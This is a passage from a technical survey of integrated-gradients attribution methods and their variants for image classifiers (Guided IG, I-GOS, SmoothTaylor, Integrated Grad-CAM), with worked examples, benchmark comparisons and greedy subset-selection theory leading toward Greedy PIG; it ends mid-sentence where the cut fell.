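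Their other results do not assume a path. The distinctive axiom in one of them is proportionality, which requires each score to be proportional to the feature's value when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. For $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at (1, 3), IG divides the total of 64 into (16, 48), in the ratio 1 to 3, while the Shapley value gives (19, 45), which violates the axiom. IG is the only method that satisfies proportionality together with linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance and non-decreasing positivity. The axiom makes sense when the features are dollars that investors put into the same pot, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that it looks less natural for machine learning.

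Another result uses a condition on slopes. If one feature's slope never exceeds another's between the baseline and the input, its score per unit of change must not exceed the other's, even if the two slopes come from different models. A feature that has not changed must get a score of zero. For smooth models, IG is again the only method that satisfies this condition along with completeness, dummy and linearity.

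The characterisation by monomials is the easiest to check by hand. A monomial is a product of powers, such as $x_1^{100} x_2$. With a baseline of zero and an input of all ones, the gradient with respect to $x_i$ along the diagonal is $m_i t^{m-1}$, where $m_i$ is the power of $x_i$ and $m$ is the sum of all the powers. Its integral is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = \int_0^1 m_i\, t^{\,m-1}\,dt = \frac{m_i}{m}.$$

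IG assigns 100/101 of the credit for $x_1^{100}x_2$ to feature 1 and 1/101 to feature 2, while the Shapley value gives each half. Many smooth functions equal their Taylor series around the baseline, which is a sum of monomials. If a method splits the credit for each monomial in proportion to its powers, and its scores for the partial sums converge to its scores for the full function, it must be IG.

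Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call the equal split naive, given the structure of the function. That is debatable when the features are mask entries, because $s^{100}$ and $s$ agree at 0 and at 1 and differ only for partly faded features. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) describes the two methods more neutrally. IG and the Shapley value both give a feature all the Taylor terms that involve it alone, but IG splits each mixed term in proportion to the features' powers, while the Shapley value splits it equally.

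Deng and colleagues also proved that the mixed terms containing exactly the features in $S$ add up to the dividend of $S$, the part of $G(S)$ that no smaller subset of $S$ accounts for. For $x_1x_2 + x_1^2x_2$ at (1, 1), the dividend of the pair is 2, because each of the two terms contributes 1. The Shapley value splits this dividend into (1, 1), while IG splits it into (7/6, 5/6).

Sarpong and Commey grant that several routes to the same formula strengthen the case for IG, but they overstate their objection that each characterisation fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. The result that combines symmetry with affine scale invariance assumes a single monotone path but derives the straight line from the axioms. The results based on proportionality, slopes and monomials cover all methods that take a model, an input and a baseline, but each needs an axiom that users may have no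 independent reason to accept. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves doubt that a single best method exists, since no cost-sharing method can have all the desirable properties.

### Sensitivity to small changes in the input

None of these axioms guarantees that similar inputs get similar scores. Lundstrom and colleagues demonstrate this with $f = |x_1 - x_2|$ and the baseline (0, 0). If $x_2$ is slightly larger than $x_1$ at the input, it is larger all along the straight line, and the model behaves like $x_2 - x_1$ the whole way. If $x_1$ is slightly larger, it behaves like $x_1 - x_2$. The signs of the scores flip between the two cases:

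| Input | Output | Integrated gradients | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1.01) | 0.01 | (−1, 1.01) | (0, 0.01) |
| (1, 0.99) | 0.01 | (1, −0.99) | (0.01, 0) |

The output is 0.01 for both inputs, yet feature 1's score jumps by 2, no matter how close together the inputs are. The Shapley values barely change, so the jump comes from the path rather than from the values on subsets. Networks with ReLU or max operations have many kinks of this kind, but a jump can occur only if the straight-line path runs along a kink rather than just crossing it.

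For a smooth model the same authors prove a limit on how fast the scores can change. Let $M$ be the steepest slope with respect to feature $i$, $L$ the fastest rate at which the gradient changes, and $r_i$ the range of feature $i$. If the input moves by a distance $d$, the score of feature $i$ moves by at most

$$\left(M + \tfrac{1}{2} r_i L\right) d.$$

A model can be smooth and still have a very large $L$. Rounding off the kink with $\sqrt{(x_1 - x_2)^2 + 0.01^2}$, for features between 0 and 1, gives $M \approx 1$ and $L = 200$, so the factor in brackets is about 101. Feature 1's score now changes gradually between the two inputs in the table, but it still goes from about −0.41 to 0.41 when the input moves by only 0.02.

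### How far IG can be from a marginal gain

People often select features by keeping those with the highest IG scores, hoping that this subset preserves the prediction. Axiotis and colleagues therefore ask how an IG score relates to a marginal gain. They start with the simplest one, the gain from adding feature $i$ to the empty set.

Let $g$ be a continuous extension with continuous second derivatives, let $\mathbf{1}$ be the mask of all ones, and let $\mathbf{1}_i$ be the mask with a 1 for feature $i$ and 0 elsewhere. The two quantities to compare are

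$$\mathrm{IG}_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial g}{\partial s_i}(t\mathbf{1})\,dt \qquad\text{and}\qquad g(\mathbf{1}_i) - g(\mathbf{0}) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial g}{\partial s_i}(t\mathbf{1}_i)\,dt.$$

In both integrals the entry for feature $i$ rises from 0 to 1. In the first one the other entries rise with it, and in the second they stay at 0. The question is how much the slope with respect to $s_i$ changes when the other entries go from 0 to $t$, and the cross second derivatives answer it. Write

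$$K = \max_{\mathbf{w},\,i}\ \Bigl|\sum_{j \neq i} \frac{\partial^2 g}{\partial s_i\,\partial s_j}(\mathbf{w})\Bigr|$$

for the largest absolute value that their sum takes for any feature at any mask. Raising all the other entries together from 0 to $t$ changes the slope by at most $Kt$, so

$$\bigl|\mathrm{IG}_i - \bigl(g(\mathbf{1}_i) - g(\mathbf{0})\bigr)\bigr| \le \int_0^1 K t\,dt = \frac{K}{2}.$$

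If the features do not interact, $K$ is 0 and each feature's IG score equals its marginal gain. For $s_1 s_2$, the only cross derivative is 1, so the bound is 1/2. The gap is also 1/2, because each feature's IG score is 1/2 and adding either feature to the empty set gains 0. The bound would therefore fail with a smaller constant. But the bound can be very loose. For a product of ten features, $K$ is 9 and the bound is 4.5, but the gap is only 1/10 because the IG scores are 1/10 and the marginal gains are 0.

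Axiotis and colleagues describe the cross derivatives as measuring correlation between variables. This is an unusual sense of correlation, because the derivatives are properties of the model, not the data. If a model just adds two columns, their cross derivative is 0 even if the columns are identical in every row of the dataset.

The bound also covers only the effect of adding a feature to the empty set. In $s_1(s_2 - s_3)$, feature 1 has an IG score of 0, and adding it to the empty set changes the output by 0, so the two measures agree. But adding it to feature 2 alone changes the output by 1, and adding it to feature 3 alone changes the output by −1.

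Linear regression gives a more practical case, and Axiotis and colleagues mention it as a setting where IG produces negative scores. Suppose a fitted model predicts $3x_1 - x_2$, and the data consist of two points: (1, 1) with target 2 and (0, 1) with target −1. The fit is perfect. Let $G$ be minus the total squared error, with removed columns set to zero and the coefficients held fixed:

| Columns kept | Predictions | $G$ |
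|---|---|---|
| none | 0, 0 | −5 |
| 1 | 3, 0 | −2 |
| 2 | −1, −1 | −9 |
| 1 and 2 | 2, −1 | 0 |

IG and Shapley values both give column 1 a score of 6 and column 2 a score of −1. Column 2 lowers $G$ by 4 on its own, but when column 1 is present, it raises $G$ by 2 and makes the fit perfect. A user who dropped every column with a negative score would therefore increase the squared error from 0 to 2.

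The bound needs second derivatives, which many image classifiers don't have everywhere. MobileNetV2, for example, has kinks because it uses clipped ReLU units. Evaluating $K$ only where the derivatives exist would be a mistake. The cross derivatives of $\max(s_1, s_2)$ are 0 everywhere off the diagonal, which would wrongly imply that there is no gap. Raising either feature alone from 0 to 1 increases the function by 1, but completeness requires the two features' attributions to sum to only 1.

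### Copies of the same feature

Axiotis and colleagues call several features redundant if the output depends on them only through the largest of their mask entries, so that including any one of them has the same effect as including them all. Their second lemma states that IG with a zero baseline gives redundant features equal scores.

Consider a model with two copies of a strong feature and one weak feature:

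$$g(w_1, w_2, w_3) = 0.9 \max(w_1, w_2) + 0.1\, w_3.$$

Along the diagonal, $w_1$ and $w_2$ are always tied, and the maximum has no gradient at a tie. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use this function to show that IG can be undefined, so the lemma requires a convention for ties. Splitting the credit evenly is the natural choice, because any smooth, symmetric approximation of the maximum would do the same. Software may not follow this convention: if a program computes $\max(a, b)$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(a - b) + b$ and takes the slope of ReLU at 0 to be 0, as is common, all the credit goes to $b$.

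With an even split, the scores are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. The two highest belong to the copies, and keeping only those two features gives an output of 0.9, while keeping features 1 and 3 would give 1.0. The Shapley values are also 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, so this is not an error in the integral. The scores divide the total fairly, but they don't show that the second copy adds nothing once the first is present.

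Axiotis and colleagues conclude that someone could replicate the top feature until its copies fill all the top places. The copies can fill only a limited number of places, because they share a fixed total of 0.9. In every row of the following table, the best single feature has a value of 0.9 and the best pair 1.0.

| Copies of the strong feature | Score of each copy | Rank of the weak feature | Value of the top-scoring feature | Value of the top two |
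|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 2nd | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 3rd | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 8 | 0.1125 | 9th | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 1st | 0.1 | 1.0 |

With two to eight copies, every copy ranks above the weak feature, so with eight copies a user would have to keep nine features to include it. With nine copies, all the scores are equal. With ten or more, the strong feature's credit is split among so many copies that the weak feature ranks first, and a user who keeps only the top-ranked feature gets an output of 0.1 instead of the 0.9 that keeping one copy would give.

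Photographs probably produce both effects, because neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information. Pixels from a large patch of scales on the sea snake could fill the top of the ranking, or the credit for the patch could be divided among so many pixels that a few isolated pixels rank above them. Axiotis and colleagues propose the rounds of Greedy PIG as a remedy.

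## Four modifications of integrated gradients

Before Greedy PIG, several groups had modified IG for images, often because its heat maps look speckled. Scattered background pixels get high scores, and strongly positive scores appear next to strongly negative ones in areas of nearly uniform colour. The methods that Axiotis and colleagues set out to generalise include Guided IG, I-GOS, SmoothTaylor and Integrated Grad-CAM. Each of these four changes a different part of the calculation, and only some still have a clear connection to subsets of the input.

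### Noise along the straight line

*Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) traces part of the speckle to the straight-line path. The output's rate of change along the path is a sum over pixels, so large terms can cancel. If one background pixel has a slope of +5 and another −5, and both brighten at the same speed, the output doesn't change, but one pixel gets positive credit and the other negative.

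On an example photograph, the output barely changed over the last 70% of the path, yet the gradient stayed large. The gradients at different points were correlated, so the irrelevant credit accumulated instead of averaging out as it would with random gradients.

Later papers point to other features of the same path. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, blame the path for introducing fine texture at the same rate as large shapes, since networks are very sensitive to fine patterns. Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, found that, averaged over 100 images, IG assigns most of its absolute credit early in the path, when the input is still close to the baseline. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) proposes averaging over several baselines taken from points along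 the line.

The network may also respond to some of those scattered pixels. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) treats it as uncertain whether such noise reflects what the model has learned or the limits of the attribution method. A cleaner heat map is easier to read, but that alone isn't evidence that it describes the network better.

### Guided IG

Guided IG keeps the path integral and changes the path. Ideally, the path would minimise the total absolute credit

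$$\ell_{\text{noise}} = \sum_i \int_0^1 \left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\gamma(t))\,\gamma_i'(t)\right| dt.$$

Without the absolute value, completeness fixes this sum at $f(x) - f(x')$. Anything above the size of that difference is positive and negative credit that cancels. Finding the best path would require knowing the network's output everywhere, so Kapishnikov and colleagues use a greedy rule:

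$$\gamma_i'(t) = \begin{cases} x_i - x'_i & \text{if } i \in L(t),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $L(t)$ contains the features with the smallest absolute slopes among those that have not yet reached their input values. For images, the program works in steps:

1. Compute the gradient at the current image.
2. Choose the 10% of unfinished pixels with the smallest absolute slopes.
3. Move them towards their values in the photograph until the image has covered this step's share of the total distance. If they all arrive too early, choose more pixels using the same gradient.
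4. Add each pixel's slope times the distance it moved to its score.

The model $g(s_1, s_2) = s_1^2 s_2$ shows the effect. Its slopes are $2s_1s_2$ and $s_1^2$, so feature 2 has the smaller slope as soon as both entries are above zero. Feature 2 therefore rises to 1 while feature 1 is still close to 0, and receives almost no credit. Feature 1 then rises and receives the rest. In the limit of small steps, the path follows the edges of the square, and the scores (0 for feature 2, 1 for feature 1) are the marginal gains for a single order, feature 2 then feature 1.

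Such a path can stray far from the straight line, through images in which some pixels are finished and others are still black. Kapishnikov and colleagues limit this with anchors, which are evenly spaced points on the straight line that the path must pass through. With $K$ anchors, the program runs Guided IG separately on $K+1$ segments and adds up the scores. For $s_1^2 s_2$, the scores move towards those of IG as the number of anchors grows:

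| Anchors | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| 20 | 0.690 | 0.310 |
| Straight line (IG) | 0.667 | 0.333 |

Guided IG needs about as many gradients as IG, but it cannot compute them in parallel for a single image because each point depends on the gradient at the previous one. IG's points are known in advance, so a graphics processor can compute the gradients at many of them at once. Guided IG can still process different images in parallel.

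Completeness and dummy hold on any path. Guided IG also preserves symmetry, because two interchangeable features with equal values have equal slopes and so move together. Sarpong and Commey say it does not preserve symmetry because the path depends on the gradient, but swapping two features also swaps their slopes.

Linearity fails because the path depends on the model. With no anchors, $s_1^2 s_2$ gives (1, 0) and $s_1 s_2$ gives (1/2, 1/2), but their sum gives (2, 0) instead of (1.5, 0.5). Affine scale invariance also fails, because changing a feature's units changes its slope and therefore its place in the order.

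Small changes in the input can also change the scores greatly. For the product $x_1 x_2$ with a baseline of zero, Guided IG without anchors gives (1/2, 1/2) at (1, 1). At (1, 1.01), feature 2 increases slightly more at the start, so its slope becomes the smaller one. It then reaches its final value first, and the scores are (1.01, 0). At (1.01, 1), the scores are (0, 1.01). IG gives each feature 0.505 in both cases.

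When features are redundant, however, as in the model $s_1 + s_2 - s_1s_2$, where either feature suffices, the feature that lags behind has the smaller slope and so catches up. Each gets 1/2, so Guided IG does not stop copies from sharing credit and filling the top of the ranking.

### Tests of Guided IG

Kapishnikov and colleagues first tested paths that start and end at the same image and pass through two random points in between. They argued that every pixel should score zero, because each such path has a reverse path that cancels it. Across 10,000 paths on 200 images, IG's mean squared score was 3.6 to 5.2 times Guided IG's, depending on the network. This test probably favours Guided IG, which is designed to keep absolute credit low.

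They also checked whether high scores fell inside objects that people had outlined. They measured the chance that a random pixel inside the outline scored higher than a random pixel outside it, which would be 0.5 if the scores were random. On about 4,000 ImageNet photographs with the Inception network, this chance was 0.655 for IG, 0.712 for Guided IG without anchors, and 0.696 for Guided IG with 20 anchors.

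Having no anchors was no longer an advantage on 165 retina images given to a model that detects diabetic eye disease. Unanchored Guided IG scored 0.619, below both IG at 0.833 and a simple edge detector at 0.643. With 20 anchors, Guided IG scored 0.863. Kapishnikov and colleagues suggest 20 as a reasonable default.

In the ImageNet test, plain IG scored 0.773, higher than Guided IG, when combined with SmoothGrad, which averages heat maps over noisy copies of a photograph. Agreement with human outlines is indirect evidence, because a network may use the background to recognise an object.

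Later comparisons mostly use insertion and deletion curves. A deletion curve plots the class probability as the tester replaces pixels with a fill colour or blur, starting with the highest-ranked. An insertion curve plots it as the tester restores pixels to a blank or blurred image in the same order. A good ranking should give a small area under the deletion curve and a large area under the insertion curve. The results for Guided IG vary with the network and the data:

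| Source | Images and network | Measure | IG | Guided IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | ImageNet, ResNet18 | Insertion minus deletion | 0.159 | 0.251 |
| Kim and colleagues | Pet breeds, VGG16 | Insertion minus deletion | 0.526 | 0.471 |
| Murphy and Shrestha | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Insertion minus deletion | 0.080 | 0.133 |
| Schut and colleagues | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Deletion (lower is better) | 0.060 | 0.102 |
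| Schut and colleagues | ImageNet, vision transformer | Deletion (lower is better) | 0.118 | 0.071 |

The deletion scores come from Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen (2026), in *Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)*, who ran Guided IG without anchors. They also ran the current version from the Guided IG group's software library, which limits the path differently and moves 25% of the pixels at a time by default. That version did slightly better than IG on all three of their networks, scoring 0.044 against IG's 0.060 on ResNet-50. Together with the retina result, this suggests that Guided IG is unreliable when nothing keeps its path near the straight line. Axiotis and colleagues also include Guided IG among the methods they compare with Greedy PIG.

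Two of these papers propose replacing the path. Kim and colleagues treat the difference between photograph and baseline as a matrix, split it into components by singular value decomposition, and add the largest components first. Their method scored 0.342 on ImageNet with ResNet18, against 0.251 for Guided IG, and took only about 16% longer than IG. This order is optimal for reconstructing the image, but Kim and colleagues say that doesn't guarantee it explains the network.

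Schut and colleagues average over many paths instead. They shuffle the pixels, divide them into blocks, and apply IG to one block at a time, with the earlier blocks at their input values and the later ones at the baseline. The method reduces to IG with a single block and to the Shapley value with one pixel per block. With eight blocks and 1,024 random orders, the deletion score on ResNet-50 fell to 0.014. The exact average keeps completeness, linearity, dummy and symmetry, so noise can be reduced without tailoring the path to the model. But each order takes about 0.23 seconds, so 1,024 orders take nearly four minutes per photograph.

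### I-GOS

The heat maps in all these methods come from sharing out credit. Qi, Khorram and Li (2020), in *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients*, use the gradients from IG to search for a mask instead. They wanted to improve an earlier method by Fong and Vedaldi, which looks for a small, smooth region whose deletion lowers the class score most. Ordinary gradient descent makes that search slow and can leave it stuck at a poor mask. Their method, I-GOS, keeps the same objective:

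$$\min_{0 \le s_i \le 1}\; g(s) + \lambda_1 \sum_i (1 - s_i) + \lambda_2\,\mathrm{TV}(s).$$

The function $g$ is the mask-scaling extension, with a heavily blurred copy of the photograph as the baseline. The first penalty grows as more of the photograph is deleted. The second is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring mask entries and so favours smooth regions over scattered dots. If every entry had to be 0 or 1 and $\lambda_2$ were 0, the objective would be $G(S)$ plus $\lambda_1$ times the number of deleted elements. I-GOS therefore comes closer than the other three methods to searching a relaxed set function, although it looks for a subset to delete rather than one to keep.

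IG enters through the search direction. Instead of the gradient at the current mask, Qi and colleagues average the gradient over points between the current mask and the empty one, usually 20 of them:

$$d(s) = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{k=1}^{20} \nabla g\!\left(\tfrac{k}{20}\,s\right).$$

They add the ordinary gradient of the penalties to $d(s)$, move the mask in the opposite direction, and clip its entries to the range from 0 to 1.

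This can help when features are redundant. In the earlier example, $g = s_1 + s_2 - s_1s_2$, the ordinary gradient at the full mask (1, 1) is (0, 0), because removing a little of one feature changes nothing while the other is fully present. The averaged gradient is 0.475 for each feature, because it includes points where both are partly removed. With $\lambda_1 = 0.1$ and no smoothness penalty, ordinary descent starting from the full mask would leave it unchanged, while I-GOS starts to delete both features.

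However, the objective improves only if the step is large enough. Lowering both entries by $\delta$ reduces $g$ by $\delta^2$ but raises the penalty by $0.2\delta$, so $\delta$ must exceed 0.2. Deleting both features completely lowers the objective from 1 to 0.2. I-GOS chooses the step size with a line search, which tries a large step first and shrinks it until the objective falls by a required amount. If no step qualifies, it takes the smallest one allowed. Qi and colleagues could not prove that the procedure converges, but it usually stopped within 10 to 20 iterations.

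A search of this kind can also produce adversarial masks, which lower the class score through odd patterns that confuse the network without removing the evidence for the class. In a photograph of a daddy longlegs, one version of I-GOS highlighted only parts of the legs, perhaps because breaking each leg was enough to reduce the network's confidence. Qi and colleagues use four guards against this:

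- the total variation penalty;
- the blurred baseline;
- fresh random noise added to the photograph at each of the 20 points;
- a coarser mask when fine detail is unnecessary, such as 28 by 28 cells enlarged to the size of the photograph.

They tested I-GOS on 5,000 random ImageNet images. The results for the VGG19 network with full-size masks include versions from which they removed one part at a time:

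| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.066 | 0.255 |
| Mask search with ordinary gradients | 0.048 | 0.416 |
| I-GOS | 0.034 | 0.525 |
| I-GOS without total variation | 0.031 | 0.371 |
| I-GOS without noise | 0.056 | 0.419 |
| I-GOS with a fixed step size | 0.039 | 0.502 |

I-GOS minimises something close to the deletion score, and the test used the same blurred baseline as the search, so the low score is not very surprising. Insertion is a more independent check. Dropping the total variation penalty improved the deletion score slightly but lowered the insertion score by 0.15, as one would expect from adversarial masks.

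A comparison at 28 by 28 cells gives more direct evidence that the search itself improved. With identical penalties, I-GOS reached a lower objective value than the older search at all three settings tested (0.224 against 0.335 in one of them). I-GOS took about 6 seconds per image on ResNet-50, compared with 17 for the older search and less than 1 for IG. I-GOS often failed when the network's prediction was wrong or its confidence was below 0.01.

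The resulting mask ranks the pixels, and cutting the ranking at different points gives subsets of different sizes. But the mask's values do not add up to the change in output, so they are not shares of the credit for that change.

### SmoothTaylor

*Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2020) aims both to avoid choosing a fixed baseline and to reduce noise. A ReLU network's output is linear within each of many small regions of its input space, and in deep networks the gradient can jump sharply from one region to the next. Averaging over many regions should smooth out these jumps.

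Their starting point is the first-order Taylor approximation of the output at $x$ from a nearby point $z$:

$$f(x) \approx f(z) + \sum_i (x_i - z_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(z).$$

SmoothTaylor draws $R$ noisy copies of the input, $z^{(r)} = x + \varepsilon^{(r)}$, where the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each feature's score is its average term:

$$A_i = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \bigl(x_i - z_i^{(r)}\bigr)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(z^{(r)}\bigr).$$

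Since $x_i - z_i^{(r)} = -\varepsilon_i^{(r)}$, this is an average of noise times slope with a minus sign, which Goh and colleagues omit when they present the method as a special case of SmoothGrad. A standard identity for Gaussian noise then gives the expected score:

$$\mathbb{E}[A_i] = -\sigma^2\,\frac{\partial^2}{\partial x_i^2}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x + \varepsilon)\bigr].$$

So the expected score measures how the smoothed output curves as the feature varies. For small amounts of noise, it is about twice the drop in output that noise in that feature alone causes. For the model $3x_1$, the expected score is 0, even though feature 1 completely determines the output. For $x_1x_2$, both expected scores are 0. With a finite number of copies, the scores also contain random error, which is larger for features with steeper slopes, so part of a SmoothTaylor map may reflect the size of the gradient.

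Goh and colleagues tested the method on the first 1,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, with two networks. They replaced the 30 highest-scoring squares of 15 by 15 pixels with random noise, one after another, and measured the area under the curve of the class score. They also measured how much neighbouring pixels in the heat map differed. Lower is better for both measures, shown here for DenseNet121:

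| Method | Area under the class-score curve | Noise in the heat map |
|---|---|---|
| IG, black baseline | 23.63 | 1.52 |
| IG, average over 20 random-noise baselines | 21.43 | 1.39 |
| SmoothTaylor, $\sigma = 0.5$, 200 copies | 21.13 | 1.16 |

Most of the improvement in the first measure came from replacing the black baseline with noise. The test fills squares with noise, which suits such a baseline. Schut and colleagues later found the same pattern for IG on ResNet-50. When they deleted pixels by replacing them with noise, the deletion score was 0.063 with a black baseline and 0.009 with a noise baseline. SmoothTaylor still needs less computation, since 200 copies need 200 gradients, while 20 baselines with 50 steps each need 1,000.

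The amount of noise matters. With $\sigma = 0.0001$ and 100 copies, the area was 23.45, almost as bad as IG with a black baseline. Goh and colleagues explain that the copies then stay in the same linear region as the photograph, where the expected score is 0, so only random remainders are left. Choosing $\sigma$ separately for each image lowered the area to 19.55, but this version had an unfair advantage because it chose $\sigma$ to minimise that same area.

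SmoothTaylor has no baseline and therefore no state in which a feature is absent, so it assigns scores without defining the value of any subset. Noise can be part of a set function if it stands for absence, as it does in Murphy and Shrestha's Reveal-IG. Its path starts with pure noise for every pixel and gradually narrows to a slightly noisy version of the photograph. Completeness holds for the expected output. When Murphy and Shrestha ranked pixels by positive scores only, insertion minus deletion on ResNet-50 was 0.234 for Reveal-IG, 0.104 for Guided IG and 0.076 for IG. Reveal-IG took about seven times as long as IG.

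### Integrated Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM explains a convolutional network through one of its hidden layers, usually the last convolutional one. The layer outputs feature maps, small grids of activations that may respond to particular shapes or textures. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each grid to get one weight per feature map. It then adds up the weighted maps, sets negative values to zero, and enlarges the result to the photograph's size.

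Like any method that takes the gradient at a single point, Grad-CAM can miss features when the output has levelled off. Sattarzadeh, Sudhakar and colleagues (2021), in *Integrated Grad-CAM*, therefore repeat the calculation on faded copies of the photograph, from black to full brightness, and average the resulting maps. Their printed formula is

$$M = \int_0^1 \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\,\Delta_k\Bigr)\,d\alpha.$$

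Here $y$ is the class score, $A^k_{ij}$ is the activation at position $(i, j)$ of feature map $k$, and $\Delta_k$ is the change in that map relative to its value for the black image.

The sum over all positions applies only to the gradients. $\Delta_k$ has no position index because it stands for the whole grid, so the result is a heat map, not a single number. *RSI-Grad-CAM* (Lucas, Lerma and colleagues, 2022) makes this clear by putting brackets around $\sum_{i,j} \partial y / \partial A^k_{ij}$. If a feature map has just two positions, with gradients 0.3 and 0.1 and changes 2 and 5, its weight is 0.4 and its contribution is the map (0.8, 2.0). Multiplying each gradient by the change at its position and adding the products would give the single number 1.1.

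Integrated Grad-CAM also loses completeness, because it multiplies each slope by the whole change since the black image, whereas IG multiplies it by the small change since the previous step. For example, if the class score equals a single activation that rises from 0 to 1, the result is $\int_0^1 \alpha\,d\alpha = 1/2$, although the score rises by 1.

The experiments used the 4,952 test images of PASCAL VOC 2007, which contain objects from 20 classes. Sattarzadeh and colleagues kept the 15% of pixels with the highest scores and measured how far the network's confidence fell. On ResNet-50, the average drop was 35.80% with Grad-CAM and 34.49% with Integrated Grad-CAM. The share of the heat map's weight that lay on the object rose from 60.08% to 60.41%. The gains on VGG16 were similarly small, and the paper reports no margins of error. Integrated Grad-CAM with 20 steps took 54.8 milliseconds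 per image, compared with 11.3 for Grad-CAM.

Lucas and colleagues, who were promoting their own variant, compared the methods on 12,525 ImageNet images with VGG-19. Grad-CAM produced some nearly blank heat maps when the class probability was close to 1, and Integrated Grad-CAM avoided this. Integrated Grad-CAM therefore addresses a real fault, even if its average gain on PASCAL VOC was slight. But its results got worse quickly when the researchers applied it to layers below the last convolutional block.

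Integrated Grad-CAM gives weights to feature maps, so the ground set is a hidden layer's feature maps rather than the photograph's pixels. A set function on feature maps would need a rule for switching off some maps while leaving others on, for example by giving the absent ones their activations on the black image. Integrated Grad-CAM never evaluates such mixtures, because all the maps change together as the photograph brightens. Lucas and colleagues also point out that absence is less clearly defined for activations than for pixels.

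### How the methods differ from IG

| Method | What it changes | Elements that receive credit | Connection to a set function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided IG | Path: pixels with small slopes move first | Pixels | Same values on subsets as IG, with a path that can run along the edges of the mask cube |
| I-GOS | Direction: the averaged gradient guides a search for a mask | Pixels or larger cells | Searches a relaxed set function for a small subset to delete |
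| SmoothTaylor | Averaging: noisy copies replace the path | Pixels | None, because no feature is ever absent |
| Integrated Grad-CAM | Ground set: a hidden layer replaces the photograph | Feature maps | Possible with a rule for absent maps, but the method does not use one |

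## Selecting features in rounds with Greedy PIG

I-GOS looks for a part of the photograph to delete. Greedy PIG looks for subsets to keep, one of each size. (PIG stands for path integrated gradients, another name for IG.) For a given size $k$, the task is to solve

$$\max_{|S| \le k} G(S).$$

Axiotis and colleagues start from the greedy algorithm, a standard shortcut when there are too many subsets to try. The algorithm begins with the empty set. At each step, it calculates the marginal gain of every element and adds the one with the highest gain. After $k$ steps it has a subset of size $k$, and the order in which elements were added also gives a subset of every smaller size.

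For some set functions, no single order can contain the best subset of every size. Take three features with the continuous extension

$$g(s) = s_1 s_2 + 0.3\,s_3.$$

Features 1 and 2 are worth 1 together and nothing separately, while feature 3 always adds 0.3. The best subset of size one is {3}, but the best of size two is {1, 2}. *Where Not to Learn* (2026) defines the best order as the one whose subsets have the highest total value over all sizes. The order 1, 2, 3 gives subsets worth 0, 1 and 1.3, for a total of 2.3. Starting with feature 3 gives 0.3, 0.3 and 1.3, for a total of 1.9.

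### What the greedy algorithm guarantees

The main result, which Nemhauser and colleagues proved in 1978, is that if $G$ is monotone and submodular and $G(\varnothing) = 0$, its value on the greedy subset of size $k$ is at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of its value on the best subset of that size. Elenberg, Khanna and colleagues (2016) recount this result in *Restricted Strong Convexity Implies Weak Submodularity*.

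The proof is short. Suppose the greedy subset so far, $S$, is worth $D$ less than the best subset $S^*$ of size $k$. Because $G$ is monotone, adding all of $S^*$ to $S$ would raise the value by at least $D$. Because $G$ is submodular, that joint gain is no larger than the sum of the gains from adding each element of $S^*$ to $S$ on its own. So at least one of these $k$ elements has a marginal gain of $D/k$ or more, and the greedy algorithm picks an element at least that good. Each step therefore leaves at most a fraction $1 - 1/k$ of the gap, and after $k$ steps at most

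$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)^k \le \frac{1}{e}$$

of the original gap remains.

For $k = 2$, the formula gives a guarantee of 3/4 of the best possible value, and the greedy algorithm sometimes achieves no more than that. Suppose the value of a set of patches is the number of different markings visible in it, out of eight. Patch A shows markings 1 to 4, patch B shows 5 to 8, and patch C shows 1, 2, 5 and 6. Each patch is worth 4 alone, so the algorithm may start with C. Its second pick then adds only two markings, for a total of 6, which is 3/4 of the 8 that A and B show together.

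Extra picks help quickly. The same argument shows that $5k$ greedy picks are worth more than 99% of the best subset of size $k$.

The function $g$ above is monotone but not submodular, since adding feature 2 increases $g$ by 0 when no other feature is present and by 1 when feature 1 is present. With $k = 2$, the greedy algorithm takes feature 3 first, because it is the only feature that increases $g$ by itself. Adding either of the others then gains nothing, so the algorithm ends at 0.3, while the best value is 1. If feature 3 were worth 0.001, the algorithm would still take it first and end at 0.001, so without submodularity the greedy algorithm is not guaranteed to reach any fixed fraction of the best value.

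### How many rounds are necessary

The greedy algorithm can calculate all the marginal gains for one pick in parallel, but it has to finish that pick before starting the next. An algorithm's adaptivity is the number of consecutive rounds it needs, where each round may evaluate many subsets in parallel as long as their number grows only polynomially with $n$, the size of the ground set. Picking $k$ elements greedily takes $k$ rounds.

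In 2018, Balkanski and Singer, in *The Adaptive Complexity of Maximizing a Submodular Function*, asked how few rounds could suffice for monotone submodular functions. They proved three results:

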